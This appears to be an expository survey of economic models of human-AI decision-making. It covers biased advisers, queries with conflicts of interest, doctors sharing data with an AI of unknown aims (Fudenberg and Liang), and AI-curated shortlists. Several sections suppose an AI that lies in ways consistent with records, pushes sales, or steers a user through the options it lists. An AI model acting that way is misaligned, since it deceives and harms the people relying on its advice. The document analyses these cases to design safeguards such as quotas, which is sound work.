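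If the same fault persists from one proposal to the next, the operator can also learn from experience. An unsound shelf leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time, and a sound one never does, so she can tell from a single accident that the shelf is unsound. The robot could prevent later accidents by asking every time the shelf is unsound. She might ignore the first request but take it into account for the next proposal. Tong finds that asking every time is better than never asking if the chance that she minds damage is somewhat higher than 12%, because the first request loses 100 points and prevents nothing.

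### How much to tell a biased source

When the AI is biased, the human may no longer want to tell it the truth about her preferences. In the dosing example, the AI adds 0.1 to whatever dose it thinks she wants, so she would like it to believe that *t* is 0.1 lower than it is. An AI that expects this will not simply believe what she reports. This is cheap talk with the roles reversed, and the same formulas apply. If *W* is 0.5, she can credibly tell the AI only whether *t* is in the top tenth of its range. This reduces her loss under full discretion from 0.031 to 0.025.

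Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026) study this problem in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, where a user searches a shopping site or other database whose owner wants to rank the results differently than she does. When they searched one shopping site for headsets costing at most $19, the second result cost $21. A user who expects this might enter a lower limit than she means, and an owner who expects her to do so might give the limit less weight.

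In the simplest example, the site earns a commission if it lists the more expensive of two headphones first and suffers a loss if the user is dissatisfied. If the commission is smaller than the loss, the user's query can determine the order. If it is larger, the site lists the expensive one first whatever she types.

For longer lists, Aryal and colleagues measure bias by how many places the site would like to move each item. They conclude that a query can't influence the results if the site wants to move every item by at least *k* − 1.5 places, where *k* is the number of items the user is looking for. This limit seems to hold only if the site can place each item independently of the others, for example by leaving some out. In a strict ranking, a site that would like to move every item down two places can't, so its best order is the user's own. They also prove that influence is possible when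 the bias is the same for all items. In a strict ranking, then, influence depends on how the bias differs between items.

A user can get more of what she wants by describing her preferences less exactly. In another of their examples, a site stocks four headphone models and shows a model only if its expected rank in the user's preferences is better than 1.9, where 1 is her favourite. If she reveals her exact ranking, the site shows her only her favourite. If she names her top two without saying which she prefers, each has an expected rank of 1.5, and the site shows both. If she names her top three in the same way, each has an expected rank of 2, and the site shows none of them.

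The user has to know the site's bias to decide how vague to make her query. Aryal and colleagues prove that finding the best query is NP-hard in general, but they give a fast method for the case where her payoff is a sum over individual items and she groups only items that are next to each other in her ranking. They tested their methods on data from Amazon and other sources, but assigned the biases at random and simulated the site's response. The tests therefore show that the calculation is feasible on large data, but not whether a real site would respond as the theory predicts.

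### When advice replaces the human's own checking

The human's knowledge also depends on her effort, which may fall when an AI is available, as in Athey, Bryan and Gans's model. Suppose the doctor can order a test that shows both her and the AI whether the state is in the upper or lower half of the full range. According to the table of interval widths, the test reduces her loss by 0.0625 if she acts alone, by 0.0156 if she also gets the AI's advice, by 0.0013 with the best cap, and not at all with full discretion.

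If the effort of ordering the test counts as a loss of 0.02, she orders it when she acts alone but not when she has the AI's advice. The loss from her decisions is 0.031 with the AI and 0.021 without it. She still prefers to have the AI, because her total loss without it, including the effort, is 0.041. But the patient, who doesn't bear the effort, gets a less accurate dose when she has the AI. A cap would prevent this, since the loss with the best cap is below 0.021 even without the test.

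Here the doctor decides about the test before she hears from the AI. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study the opposite order, in which the human hears the AI's advice first and then decides how much to investigate. The AI in their model has no aims of its own, and the human draws the correct conclusions from its advice. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting the effort she spends investigating, which increases with the amount of uncertainty she removes.

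If there are only two possible states, advice never lowers the average quality of her decisions. Suppose she investigates until the probability she assigns to disease falls to 10% or rises to 90%. If the AI's advice moves her to 70%, she still investigates until she reaches one of those limits. If it moves her to 95%, she stops at once, but she is already more certain than her own investigation would have made her.

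With three states, advice can make the doctor stop investigating too early. Of every 100 patients in one of their examples, 10 are severe cases who would each gain 3 points from treatment, 30 are mild cases who would each gain 1 point, and 60 would each lose 3 points. Without the AI, the doctor investigates, and her decisions are worth 36.4 points. Subtracting 24.4 points for her effort leaves 12. If an AI identifies the severe cases perfectly, she treats those 10 patients, for 30 points, and neither investigates nor treats the others. Her decisions are then worth 17.6% less, but she is 18 points better off once her effort is counted.

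Before the AI arrived, an investigation could turn up either a severe or a mild case, and the severe cases helped to justify the effort. With those gone, she could still find the mild cases, but a gain of 1 point for one patient in three was not worth the effort. Chen and colleagues show that the result still holds if the numbers change slightly. They also give a general test, based on a graph of the quality of her final decisions against her beliefs when she starts to investigate. Some advice will lower that quality if, and only if, the graph somewhere rises above a straight line between two of its points.

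Advice can also shift her effort to the wrong question. In another example, a doctor sorts patients into three serious categories and a routine one. She earns 30 points for correctly identifying a serious case and 5 for a routine one. On her own, she concentrates on telling the serious categories apart and never classifies anyone as routine. When an AI often tells her that a case is probably routine, she starts using that category and spends less effort on the others. Her average score falls slightly, from 4.59 to 4.57. With effort measured in the same way, this can't happen if all categories are equally important or if there are only three categories.

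A more informative AI does not necessarily solve the problem. In the treatment example, the value of her decisions is 36.4 points when the AI says nothing. As the AI identifies the severe cases for a growing share of patients, the value falls to 30. If the AI then reveals the exact condition of a growing share of patients, the value rises to 60, but it gets back to 36.4 only when that share reaches about 21%.

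Making the AI's output easier to understand can have a similar effect. If reading it takes her more effort than investigating for herself, she ignores it and decides as well as she would have alone. If it takes no effort, she reads it and may stop investigating. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who deploys such a system record how much follow-up testing and checking people do, as well as their final decisions.

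## How much to show an AI whose aims are unknown

A hospital that passes patients' records to an AI can send only each patient's age and main complaint, or it can add scans, genetic tests and the doctor's notes. Each extra item may improve the AI's recommendations if the AI wants to help, but gives it another way to mislead if it doesn't.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study how much a human should show an AI when she can't tell whether it wants exactly what she wants or wants her to do as badly as possible. When she is uncertain about the size of an AI's bias, she can cap its choices and rely on the aims they share, but the harmful AI here shares none of her aims.

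In one model, a doctor decides whom to treat. She scores one point for treating a patient who needs treatment, loses one for treating a patient who doesn't, and scores zero for leaving a patient untreated. From past records, she knows what share of each patient group, such as an age bracket, needs the treatment. She then picks another attribute to show the AI. She knows how many patients have this attribute but not how it relates to their need for treatment.

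The AI knows that relation exactly. It reports the share of patients who need treatment, both among those with the attribute and among those without it. She treats each group whose reported share is at least one half. A harmful AI can lie about these shares, but she will notice if they are inconsistent with the rate in her records. Lin and Liu's adviser faced a similar check, since it could change anything except how often it sent each message.

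### A lie that fits the records

Suppose 40 of every 100 patients need treatment, and exactly those 40 have the attribute.

| | 40 patients with the attribute | 60 patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number who need treatment | 40 | 0 |
| Number according to a harmful AI | 0 | 40 |

A helpful AI reports the truth. The doctor treats the right 40 patients and scores 0.4 per patient in the group, which is the best case. A harmful AI also reports 40 patients in need, which agrees with her records, but it reports that two thirds of the patients without the attribute need treatment. She treats all 60 of them, though none need it, and scores −0.6. If she shows the AI nothing, she treats nobody and scores 0.

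Fudenberg and Liang assume that she judges each choice by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. One can read the weight on the worst case, *w*, as the probability that the AI is harmful. Showing this attribute is then worth

0.4(1 − *w*) − 0.6*w* = 0.4 − *w*.

It is better than showing nothing if *w* is below 0.4, which means the weight on the best case is above 0.6. But she may have something even better to show.

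### Why rare attributes are safer

Now take a group in which 25 of 100 patients need treatment. The AI can get the doctor to treat at most 50, twice the number in need, just as the earlier AI could say yes to 60 patients when 30 needed the drug.

Suppose the attribute marks 10 patients. The AI can persuade her to treat those 10, but not the other 90, because it would have to claim that at least 45 of the 90 need treatment. She gains 0.10 if all 10 need treatment and loses 0.10 if none do. Similarly, if an attribute marks any share *q* up to 25%, the most she can gain or lose is *q*.

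She can't check whether the AI uses the attribute properly, because she doesn't know what the attribute means for treatment. But she can decide how many patients the AI can influence. If she is willing to risk treating 10 patients in 100 needlessly, she can show an attribute that 10 patients have, or several rarer ones that together cover 10.

A more common attribute is worse in both cases. If 40 patients have it and only 25 need treatment, at least 15 of the 40 don't. She then gains at most 0.10 and may lose 0.40. If half the group has the attribute, she can't gain anything and may lose 0.50.

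More detail doesn't help either. A helpful AI ends up dividing the patients into those she should treat and those she shouldn't, and a single yes-or-no attribute can make that division. Finer detail only gives a harmful AI more ways to regroup them.

The possible gain and loss are equal, so a doctor who puts more weight on the best case should show an attribute that marks the full 25%, and one who puts more weight on the worst case should show nothing. A doctor with a fixed limit on the harm she will accept should show an attribute that marks 1% or 10%.

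### Trust, hedge and distrust

Fudenberg and Liang plot the worst and best case for everything the doctor could show, and keep the combinations that no other choice improves on, which they call the efficient frontier. One end is the *distrust point*, where she shows nothing and gets the same score whatever the AI wants. The other end is the *trust point*, where the attribute is exactly as common as the need for treatment, so a helpful AI can select the patients perfectly. If less than a third or more than two thirds of a group need treatment, the frontier is a straight line between these points.

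When between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment, the AI has more room to lie. If 40 patients in 100 need treatment, it can get the doctor to treat as many as 80. If the attribute marks 30 patients, a harmful AI can get her to treat either those 30 or the other 70. If the attribute marks slightly fewer than 20, more than 80 are left unmarked, and the AI can't get her to treat all of them. This is the *hedge point*, where she gains or loses about 0.20.

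Moving from the hedge point to the trust point improves the best case by another 0.20 but worsens the worst case by 0.40. She should therefore show nothing if the best case has a weight below one half, hedge if the weight is between one half and two thirds, and show the full attribute only if it is above two thirds. At a weight of 0.63, showing the attribute in the original example is better than showing nothing, but showing the rarer attribute is better still. She could create the rarer attribute by passing on the marker for slightly fewer than half of the patients who have it, chosen at random.

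If more than half of a group need treatment and the doctor has no further information, she treats everyone. The attribute can help her decide whom not to treat. The table gives the scores for four groups, calculated from Fudenberg and Liang's formulas.

| Share who need treatment | Distrust | Hedge: worst, best | Trust: worst, best | Weight on worst case at which she stops trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
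| 25% | 0 | none | −0.25, 0.25 | 50% |
| 40% | 0 | −0.20, 0.20 | −0.60, 0.40 | 33% |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0, 0.08 | −0.48, 0.52 | 48% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0, 0.60 | −0.35, 0.65 | 12.5% |

Groups near 50% are the hardest to protect, because the AI can plausibly claim that almost any set of patients needs treatment. In the 52% group, a safe attribute can single out only 4% of patients.

As the doctor becomes more pessimistic, she first hedges in the 65% group, where hedging lowers the best case by only 0.05. She hedges next in the 40% group. In the 52% group, hedging lowers the best case from 0.52 to 0.08, so she does not hedge there until she gives the worst case almost as much weight as the best. Once the weight on the worst case passes one half, she stops showing the AI anything in any group.

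Among groups between one third and two thirds, she withdraws first from those where the need is more lopsided. Fudenberg and Liang's summary omits this limit, but the 25% group is more lopsided than the other three, and she trusts the AI there until the end.

### A quota instead of a report

Fudenberg and Liang gave the doctor a stronger safeguard in the June 2026 revision of *Friend or Foe*. She fixes how many patients in each group will get the treatment, and the AI chooses which ones.

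With a quota of 40 in the original example, a harmful AI can pick 40 patients who don't need treatment, but it can no longer get her to treat 60. Her worst case improves from −0.60 to −0.40, and the best case is still 0.40. Letting the AI choose is then worthwhile whenever the best case has a weight above one half. The same threshold applies to every group, and a hedge point is no longer necessary.

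A quota never leaves her worse off than asking for a report, because she could set the quota at whatever number of patients the report would have led her to treat. The AI would then influence only which patients she treats, not how many. A hospital can also audit a quota by counting, without having to understand the AI's reasoning.

But the quota doesn't give her more gain for the same risk. If the AI sees unrestricted information, every improvement in the best case still makes the worst case worse by the same amount. This assumes that a needless treatment does as much harm as a needed one does good. If it does three times as much harm, a quota of 25 in the 25% group gains at most 0.25 and may lose 0.75, so it is worthwhile only if she gives the best case a weight above three quarters.

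### Evidence that can settle for treatment but never against it

To get a better tradeoff between gain and risk, the doctor has to limit what the attribute can reveal. Suppose she knows that some heart rhythm patterns may prove that a patient needs treatment, but that none can prove that a patient doesn't. Then some of the patients the AI picks will benefit, even if it deliberately picks the least suitable ones.

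In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 8 of 18 patients need treatment, and the doctor gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted information and a quota of 8, she gains 8 points at best and loses 8 at worst, for a weighted average of −2, so she would do better without the AI.

Now suppose that a patient's chance of needing treatment is at least one third, whatever the attribute shows. She sets a quota of 3. In the best case, the attribute identifies 3 patients who certainly need treatment, and she gains 3 points. The other 15 each have a chance of one third, which accounts for the remaining 5 patients in need. In the worst case, the AI picks 3 patients whose chance is one third. On average, one of them needs treatment and two don't, so she loses 1 point. The weighted average is now half a point above zero.

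The same calculation gives the best lower limit for any group in which less than half need treatment. Let *p* be the share who need it and *l* the lowest chance that the attribute can indicate. The attribute can identify at most a share (*p* − *l*)/(1 − *l*) of patients as certain to need treatment, and this is her quota. Treating them gains her 1 point each in the best case and loses 1 − 2*l* each in the worst, so her weighted average is

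(*p* − *l*)/(1 − *l*) − 2*w*(*p* − *l*).

This is highest when

*l* = 1 − √((1 − *p*)/(2*w*)).

If the formula gives a number below zero, she should not restrict the attribute. If it gives *p* or more, she should show nothing. In the 25% group, she should leave the attribute unrestricted when the weight on the worst case is up to 37.5%, restrict it between 37.5% and 67%, and show nothing above that.

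She never gains by limiting how strongly the attribute can indicate that a patient needs treatment. Stronger evidence lets a helpful AI find patients who are certain to benefit. It also lets her set a smaller quota, so a harmful AI mistreats fewer people. In groups where more than half need treatment, the rule reverses, and the attribute can be allowed to prove that a patient doesn't need treatment but not that a patient does.

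With these restrictions, the order in which she stops relying on the AI depends only on how far the share of patients who need treatment in each group is from 50%. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, that share is 10%, 70% and 44% in three age groups. By their formula, she stops relying on the AI in the 10% group when the weight on the worst case reaches 56%, in the 70% group at 71%, and in the 44% group only at 90%. The lower limit can't be higher than the group's average, so it protects her best when that average is close to 50%. A harmful AI then can't avoid choosing many patients who benefit.

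At high weights, though, the AI has little left to do. At a weight of 80%, it would choose fewer than 6 of every 100 patients in the 44% group, and her weighted gain would be about 0.003 per patient.

The doctor may also lack the knowledge to set a reliable lower limit, because that requires knowing something about how the attribute relates to need, which was her original problem. If she believes in the limit of one third when some patterns actually rule out any need for treatment, the 3 patients in the example may all be wrong choices. In that case her weighted average falls to −0.75 points, and she would have done better to show nothing. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as something she can choose and leave open how to derive them from real data.

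### An AI that wants sales

A drug company's AI probably aims to sell the drug, not to harm patients. In the original example, such an AI would still tell the harmful lie, because treating 60 patients sells more of the drug than treating 40. In the 25% group, with an attribute that marks 25 patients, the AI would always get those 25 treated. If they are the patients in need, the doctor scores 0.25, as she would with a helpful AI. If the attribute is unrelated to need, only about 6 of the 25 benefit, and she scores −0.125.

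A quota is much more effective against this AI than it would be in the worst case. Because the quota fixes the number of sales, the AI gains nothing by choosing the wrong patients, unless some patients are worth more to the company than others. A doctor who plans for a purely malevolent AI may therefore refuse help she could have used safely.

Fudenberg and Liang leave partly shared aims for future work. One step of their 2025 argument is that a yes-or-no attribute is always enough, and they note that this no longer holds if the AI could also be a third type that is partly aligned.

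### When the records are wrong

The check on lies compares the AI's report with past records, so errors in those records weaken it. Suppose the records show that 40% of patients need treatment, but the true share is 25%. A harmful AI that bases its lie on the records can get the doctor to treat 60 patients who don't need it, compared with at most 50 if the records were accurate. A helpful AI that reports the true share contradicts the records, so the doctor may think it is lying.

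A quota is less sensitive to this mistake. If she sets it at 40 because of the wrong records, she scores between 0.10 and −0.40. The quota is too high, but it still limits how many patients she treats needlessly.

Fudenberg and Liang assume accurate records because they define the groups by characteristics whose relation to treatment success is already well understood. That assumption suits an established treatment better than a new one. Their doctor also makes a single decision and never sees the results. In practice she could start with a few patients and learn something about the AI from their results, although those patients would bear the risk.

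### Weighing more than the extremes

The best case combines a helpful AI with an ideal attribute, and the worst case combines a harmful AI with the least favourable one. But a helpful AI may get a useless attribute, and a harmful AI may get an excellent one. In an appendix to the 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang separate uncertainty about the AI's aims from uncertainty about the attribute, for groups in which fewer than a third need treatment.

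If the AI is helpful, the worst kind of attribute is one unrelated to need. The AI says so, and the doctor scores 0. If the AI is harmful but the attribute marks exactly the patients in need, the AI can't get the others treated, since there are too many of them. The most it can do is call the attribute useless, and she again scores 0. In the 25% group, let *h* be the probability that the AI is harmful and *u* the probability that the attribute is as unfavourable as possible. Her expected score is then

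0.25(1 − *h*)(1 − *u*) − 0.25*hu* = 0.25(1 − *h* − *u*).

She should show the attribute only if *h* and *u* add up to less than 1. If she thinks the attribute is 80% likely to be unfavourable, the AI must be more than 80% likely to be helpful for her to gain by showing it. If the attribute is equally likely to be ideal or unfavourable, the threshold is 50%, the same as when she considered only the two extremes.

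## When the AI draws up a shortlist and the human picks

With a shortlist, the AI narrows the options and the human makes the final choice, whereas a quota lets the AI choose which patients get a treatment. Song and colleagues call an AI that draws up a shortlist a *curator*. It ranks *m* options and shows the top *k*, and the human picks the one she likes best. A map service does this when it offers two or three routes, as does a chatbot when it gives several valid answers to one question.

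The human has a true ranking of the options but sees it with noise, so she sometimes picks the wrong one. The AI's ranking may be noisy too. A shortlist can help her by removing options she might have picked by mistake, but it harms her if it removes the option she truly ranks first.

### A noisy ranking of three options

The usual model of such errors is the *Mallows model*, which dates from 1957. It counts *inversions*, meaning pairs of options that are in the wrong order. The probability of a ranking is proportional to

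exp(−φ × number of inversions),

where φ measures accuracy. If φ is zero, all rankings are equally likely. If φ is large, the true ranking almost always comes out.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C and φ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each inversion then halves a ranking's probability. Dividing each weight in the table by their total, 2.625, gives the ranking's probability.

| Ranking | Inversions | Weight | Probability |
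|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/2 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1/2 | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1/4 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1/4 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/8 | 4.8% |

Someone with this accuracy puts A first 57.1% of the time. She picks A 66.7% of the time when choosing only between A and B, and 76.2% of the time when choosing only between A and C. She confuses two options less often when they are further apart in the true order.

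### When both want the same option

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2024) studies shortlists drawn up by an AI that shares the human's goal. In its example, a doctor has to find the right label for a scan. She has talked to the patient and the AI has learned from a lot of data, so they make different mistakes. The AI decides alone if it shows her only one label, and she decides alone if it shows her all of them.

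Suppose there are three labels, A is correct, and both sides have the accuracy in the table. An AI that shows two labels leaves out C 57.1% of the time, B 28.6% of the time and A 14.3% of the time. The doctor's chance of ending up with A is

0.571 × 0.667 + 0.286 × 0.762 = 0.599.

Either of them alone would be right 57.1% of the time, so the shortlist improves on both. Researchers call this *complementarity*.

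Donahue and colleagues prove that a shortlist of two always has this effect in the Mallows model if both sides are equally accurate, however many labels there are. Their proof pairs each case in which the doctor corrects a wrong first choice by the AI with a case in which she rejects a right one. Swapping the correct label with the one the AI ranked first, in both rankings, turns the first case into the second. With a shortlist of two, this swap removes exactly one inversion from the AI's ranking and adds at least one to the doctor's. The correction is therefore at least as likely as the mistake, and more likely in some pairs.

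Longer lists can work too. In simulations with five options and a different model of noise, Donahue and colleagues found that lists of two, three and four all did better than either the human or the AI alone. Song and colleagues later proved for the Mallows model that an AI as accurate as the human helps with any list of more than one option and fewer than all, as long as it agrees with the human about every option she values.

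The gain disappears if the doctor is *anchored*, meaning she takes the AI's order as the true one and adds her own errors to it. In the example with three labels, she then picks A only 47.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% when the AI decides alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring always makes the result worse than the AI's own first choice, for any list length and any accuracy on either side. The doctor's errors no longer depend on which label is correct, so they can't offset the AI's. In their simulations of partial anchoring, a short enough list still helped. This is a reason for the doctor to form her own ranking before she looks at the list.

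The benefit of a shortlist also depends on how much the human and the AI differ in accuracy. Donahue and colleagues find that with three options and a shortlist of two, a more accurate human gains from a less accurate AI if her accuracy φ is at most 30% higher than the AI's and at most 0.3 higher. When the AI is more accurate, the range in which the pair does better than the AI alone is much narrower. Suppose one side has a φ of 1 and would be right 66.5% of the time alone, while the other has a φ of 1.3 and would be right 74.2% of the time. If the human is the more accurate one, they are right 74.3% of the time together, slightly more often than she would be alone. If the AI is more accurate, they are right only 71.4% of the time. That is still much better than the human would do alone, but she would do better to accept the AI's first choice.

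The roles differ because, as the AI becomes more accurate, its shortlist soon includes the right option almost every time, and further accuracy then adds little. The human makes the final choice, so her accuracy affects the result directly.

### Leaving out the option she might pick by mistake

In November 2025, Song and colleagues extended the model to an AI whose true ranking differs from the human's. In their opening example, Alice chooses among three routes. Her true order is 1, 2, 3, and only route 1 has any value to her. She recognises this order 90% of the time and puts route 2 ahead of route 1 the other 10%, so on her own she picks the best route 90% of the time.

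Song and colleagues assume the map service ranks the routes 1, 3, 2 without noise, so it shows her routes 1 and 3. She never confuses these two, so she picks route 1 every time. A service with her ranking would show routes 1 and 2, and she would pick the wrong one 10% of the time.

The paper's first theorem generalises this. It compares two AIs that are identical except that, in their true rankings, the first places option *i* above option *j*, as the user does, and the second places *j* above *i*. With the second AI, the user is less likely to end up with *i* than with the first, and more likely to end up with each of the other options. This is because the second AI more often lists *j* in place of *i*, and she is less likely to choose *j* over the other options on the list.

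If both options are worthless to her, the swap helps, because she becomes more likely to choose each option she does value. If *i* is her most valuable option, the swap hurts, because some of her choices move from *i* to something worse. The theorem holds for any noise model in which an extra inversion always makes a ranking less likely and the names of the options don't matter.

When only her favourite has value, repeated swaps lead to the best and worst AI for her. The best AI ranks her favourite first and the other options in the reverse of her order, so her second choice comes last. The worst AI ranks her second choice first, keeps the others in her order and puts her favourite last. The table shows all six possible AIs for the example with A, B and C, when both sides have an accuracy of 0.69 and the AI shows two options.

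| AI's true ranking | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|
| A, C, B | 62.6% |
| A, B, C (her own) | 59.9% |
| *Acting alone* | *57.1%* |
| C, A, B | 53.1% |
| B, A, C | 49.0% |
| C, B, A | 31.3% |
| B, C, A | 29.9% |

Only one of the five AIs that disagree with her is better for her than the AI that agrees. The other four leave her worse off than if she had acted alone. An AI that shows her two options at random also leaves her worse off than acting alone, and with it she gets option A 47.6% of the time.

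Song and colleagues suggest that users might sometimes benefit from less personalisation, for example by deleting cookies. The table gives little support for doing this routinely. It helps only if the AI still knows the user's favourite option and becomes less accurate about the others, and she has no obvious way to arrange that.

### When the other options are worth something

So far B has been as worthless as C. If B has some value, leaving it out has a drawback. She confuses C with A less often than she confuses B with A, but each mistake is worse. With three options and a list of two, moving from the ranking A, B, C to A, C, B helps her if

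(value of A − value of B) / (value of B − value of C) > *q*(2 + *q*)/(1 − *q*),

where *q* is exp(−φ) for her own accuracy φ. The AI's accuracy affects how much she gains or loses but not which of the two happens.

At an accuracy of 0.69, *q* is ½ and the right-hand side is 2.5, so A's lead over B must be more than 2.5 times B's lead over C. If C is worth nothing, B must be worth less than 29% of A. The required ratio falls to about 1.4 at an accuracy of 1 and rises to about 28 at an accuracy of 0.1. A user who chooses almost at random confuses A with C nearly as often as with B, so her list should include B, which is better than C.

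For longer lists of options, Song and colleagues give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. Disagreement over two options hurts the user if she is very inaccurate or if both options are nearly as good as her favourite. Disagreement helps her if she is reasonably accurate, the two options are far enough apart in her ranking, and some other option is far more valuable than both.

In one of the paper's examples, a user with an accuracy of 1 values four options at 100, 2, 1 and 1 points. The first AI shares her ranking, and the second swaps options 2 and 3. Each AI shows her two of its own top three options, most often its top two. She gets 73.6 points on average from a list of options 1 and 2, and 84.6 from a list of options 1 and 3. The second AI shows options 1 and 3 together more often than the first does, so she does better with it.

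Song and colleagues' general condition guarantees this result if her favourite is worth at least 32 times as much as option 2. Here it is worth 50 times as much, though a direct calculation shows that 1.7 times would be enough.

Whether she should use either AI depends on how often it shows its top two options. Alone, she gets 65.0 points. If each AI shows its top two options 80% of the time and each of the other two pairs 10% of the time, she gets 67.5 points with the first AI and 75.2 with the second. If these shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, her favourite is missing from a quarter of the lists, and she gets 58.4 points with the first AI and 61.1 with the second, both less than she gets alone.

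In general, no single ranking of AIs holds for every user. Song and colleagues compare an AI that ranks ten options as the user does with one that reverses the order of the user's bottom five. Which AI is better for the user depends on how accurate the user and the AI are.

### Mistakes that depend on value

The Mallows model makes the strong assumption that a person's chance of confusing two options depends on the options' positions in the ranking, not their values. In the example with four options, the user prefers an option worth 2 to one worth 100 in 27% of comparisons, and she would do so just as often if the better option were worth a million.

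A *random utility model* instead adds a random error to the value of each option and ranks the results. In the version called *Plackett–Luce*, the chance of picking the better of two options whose values differ by *d* is

1/(1 + exp(−*d*/β)),

where β measures the noise. To make her choose the option worth 2 over the one worth 100 in 27% of cases, β has to be 98. But with that much noise, she also chooses an option worth 1 over the one worth 100 in almost 27% of cases. Replacing option 2 with option 3 then hardly changes how often she is wrong, and her average score falls slightly, by less than 0.1 points.

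With less noise, the replacement does help the user, but by no more than about 0.1 points when the list contains her favourite, compared with 10.9 in the Mallows model. Song and colleagues also ran simulations with the Plackett–Luce model and found that when the values were very unequal, all AIs that put the user's favourite first gave her nearly the same result.

A large benefit therefore requires two options that people easily confuse even though one is much better. For example, two routes may look alike on a map that doesn't show a long delay on one of them. When people mostly confuse options of similar value, as seems likely for films or restaurants, disagreement with the AI can bring much less benefit.

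### A different ranking is not a different aim

Song and colleagues call an AI misaligned if its ranking differs from the user's. Their AI shows the top of its own ranking without considering what the user will pick, unlike the biased advisers who choose each message for its effect.

An AI that shared her aims and understood her mistakes would also leave out B. If it had no noise and had to show two options, it would show A and C, and she would pick A 76.2% of the time. An AI that had her exact ranking and showed its top two would list A and B, and she would pick A only 66.7% of the time. She benefits from a list that makes her less likely to err, and an AI doesn't need different aims to provide one.

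*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, by Dieckow and Murena (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for a user who makes a series of decisions and may accept or reject each suggestion. An AI that simply suggests the best action for the task can leave her worse off than if she had no help. To be useful, it has to estimate when she will accept a suggestion and what she will do if she rejects it.

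An AI with other aims, such as a shopping assistant with a sponsor, could use the same knowledge of her mistakes. Suppose it wants her to pick B. If it shows A and B, she picks B a third of the time. If it leaves out A and shows B and C, she picks B two thirds of the time and has no chance of getting A. Song and colleagues' curator never chooses a list to steer her toward the option it wants, so their results don't show whether a curator that did so would help her.

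The most helpful AI in the theorem ranks the human's favourite first, which makes the shortlist look unnecessary. In the route example, the map service has no noise, so Alice could take its first suggestion every time and do just as well. She does better with the shortlist than she would alone, but no better than the AI alone, so this is not complementarity.

Song and colleagues use a different standard, *uplift*, which a system meets if every type of user does better with it than alone. Uplift is weaker than complementarity because the AI may do even better alone, but stronger because it fails if even one type of user does worse. They argue that how well the AI performs alone is not well defined when users have different preferences, since its first choice may be right for one user and wrong for another. Nobody can then rely on the first suggestion, and the list has a clearer purpose.

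### One AI for users who disagree

Suppose an AI serves several types of user and can't tell which type it is facing. One possible goal is to maximise *utilitarian welfare*, the average of the users' expected payoffs, weighted by how common each type is. The AI can do this without noise, by always showing the shortlist with the highest average payoff. Adding noise would only mix in the averages of other shortlists, none of which is higher.

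This argument assumes that the AI ranks the options correctly. If its top two options appeal to only 1% of users, some noise raises the average by putting other options on the list.

Song and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, even if each user values only her favourite. But they formulate the problem for standard optimisation software, which solved cases with 20 options and 720 types of user in under three minutes, so computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a short list. The AI's designer also has to know how common each type is, and the model assumes that all users are equally choosy, so they all value their favourites equally.

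The shortlist that works best for users on average can harm a minority. If 99% of users have one set of preferences and 1% have completely different ones, that shortlist will follow the preferences of the 99%. The remaining 1% may never see anything they want, although they would sometimes have found it without the AI.

Noise can solve this problem. In Song and colleagues' example, there are three types of user, who value only A, only B and only C. The AI shows two options, and the users are so inaccurate that they choose between them almost at random. The table assumes 100 options and equally common types. The noisy AI's true ranking is A, B, C, then all the others, and its accuracy is 0.69.

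| Arrangement | Wants A | Wants B | Wants C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two options, no noise | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Two options, with noise | 38% | 28% | 16% | 27% |
| A, B and C, no noise | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Without noise, the AI always shows A and B, and users who want C lose even their 1% chance. With noise, users of every type do much better than they would alone, although the average falls by 6 points. Song and colleagues expect that a small amount of noise will often be enough. Users who want an option benefit even if it appears only occasionally, and most other users can recognise that it isn't for them. That recognition requires users who are more accurate than the ones in the table.

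They see this as an argument for the randomness, or above-zero temperature, that most language models use by default. They also suggest a lower temperature where opinions are more diverse. Their own example seems to support the opposite, since the AI needs randomness in that example because the users want different things.

The last row of the table shows a simpler remedy, a list of three. It gives every type the same chance, and the average is as high as with the best list of two. Song and colleagues prove that when each user values only her favourite, an AI that always shows exactly the users' favourites achieves uplift, provided that these don't include every option. No other AI without noise that achieves uplift has a higher average. But the list has to hold all the favourites, so with a large and varied group of users it may be too long to help much.

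### When no shortlist helps everyone

If the list can't hold all the favourites, uplift may be impossible with any amount of noise. Suppose again that three types of user want A, B and C, but each would find her favourite 90% of the time by herself. If the AI shows two options, each list leaves out at least one of the three favourites. On average, a favourite can then appear on at most two thirds of the lists, so at least one type of user gets hers no more than 67% of the time, compared with 90% alone.

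The same counting argument works for any number of favourites. If *n* types of user have different favourites and the list holds *k* options, some type sees her favourite at most *k*/*n* of the time. If each type values only her favourite and picks it more often than that on her own, no AI can help every type. Song and colleagues prove that when users also value other options, deciding whether any AI achieves uplift is NP-hard. Checking whether a particular AI achieves it is easy as long as its lists are short.

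Even when uplift is possible, requiring it can lower the average. In one set of simulations, Song and colleagues used six options, worth 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 to each user according to her own ranking. The difference was largest when most users had similar preferences. The best AI then averaged 0.989 without the requirement and 0.954 with it, so protecting the less common types lowered the average by about 3.5%.

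Their test on real preferences uses a survey in which about 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The researchers kept five kinds and asked which three a restaurant should put on its menu. Tastes varied widely. All 120 possible rankings of the five kinds occurred, only 126 people shared the most common one, and it took the 33 most common to cover half the group.

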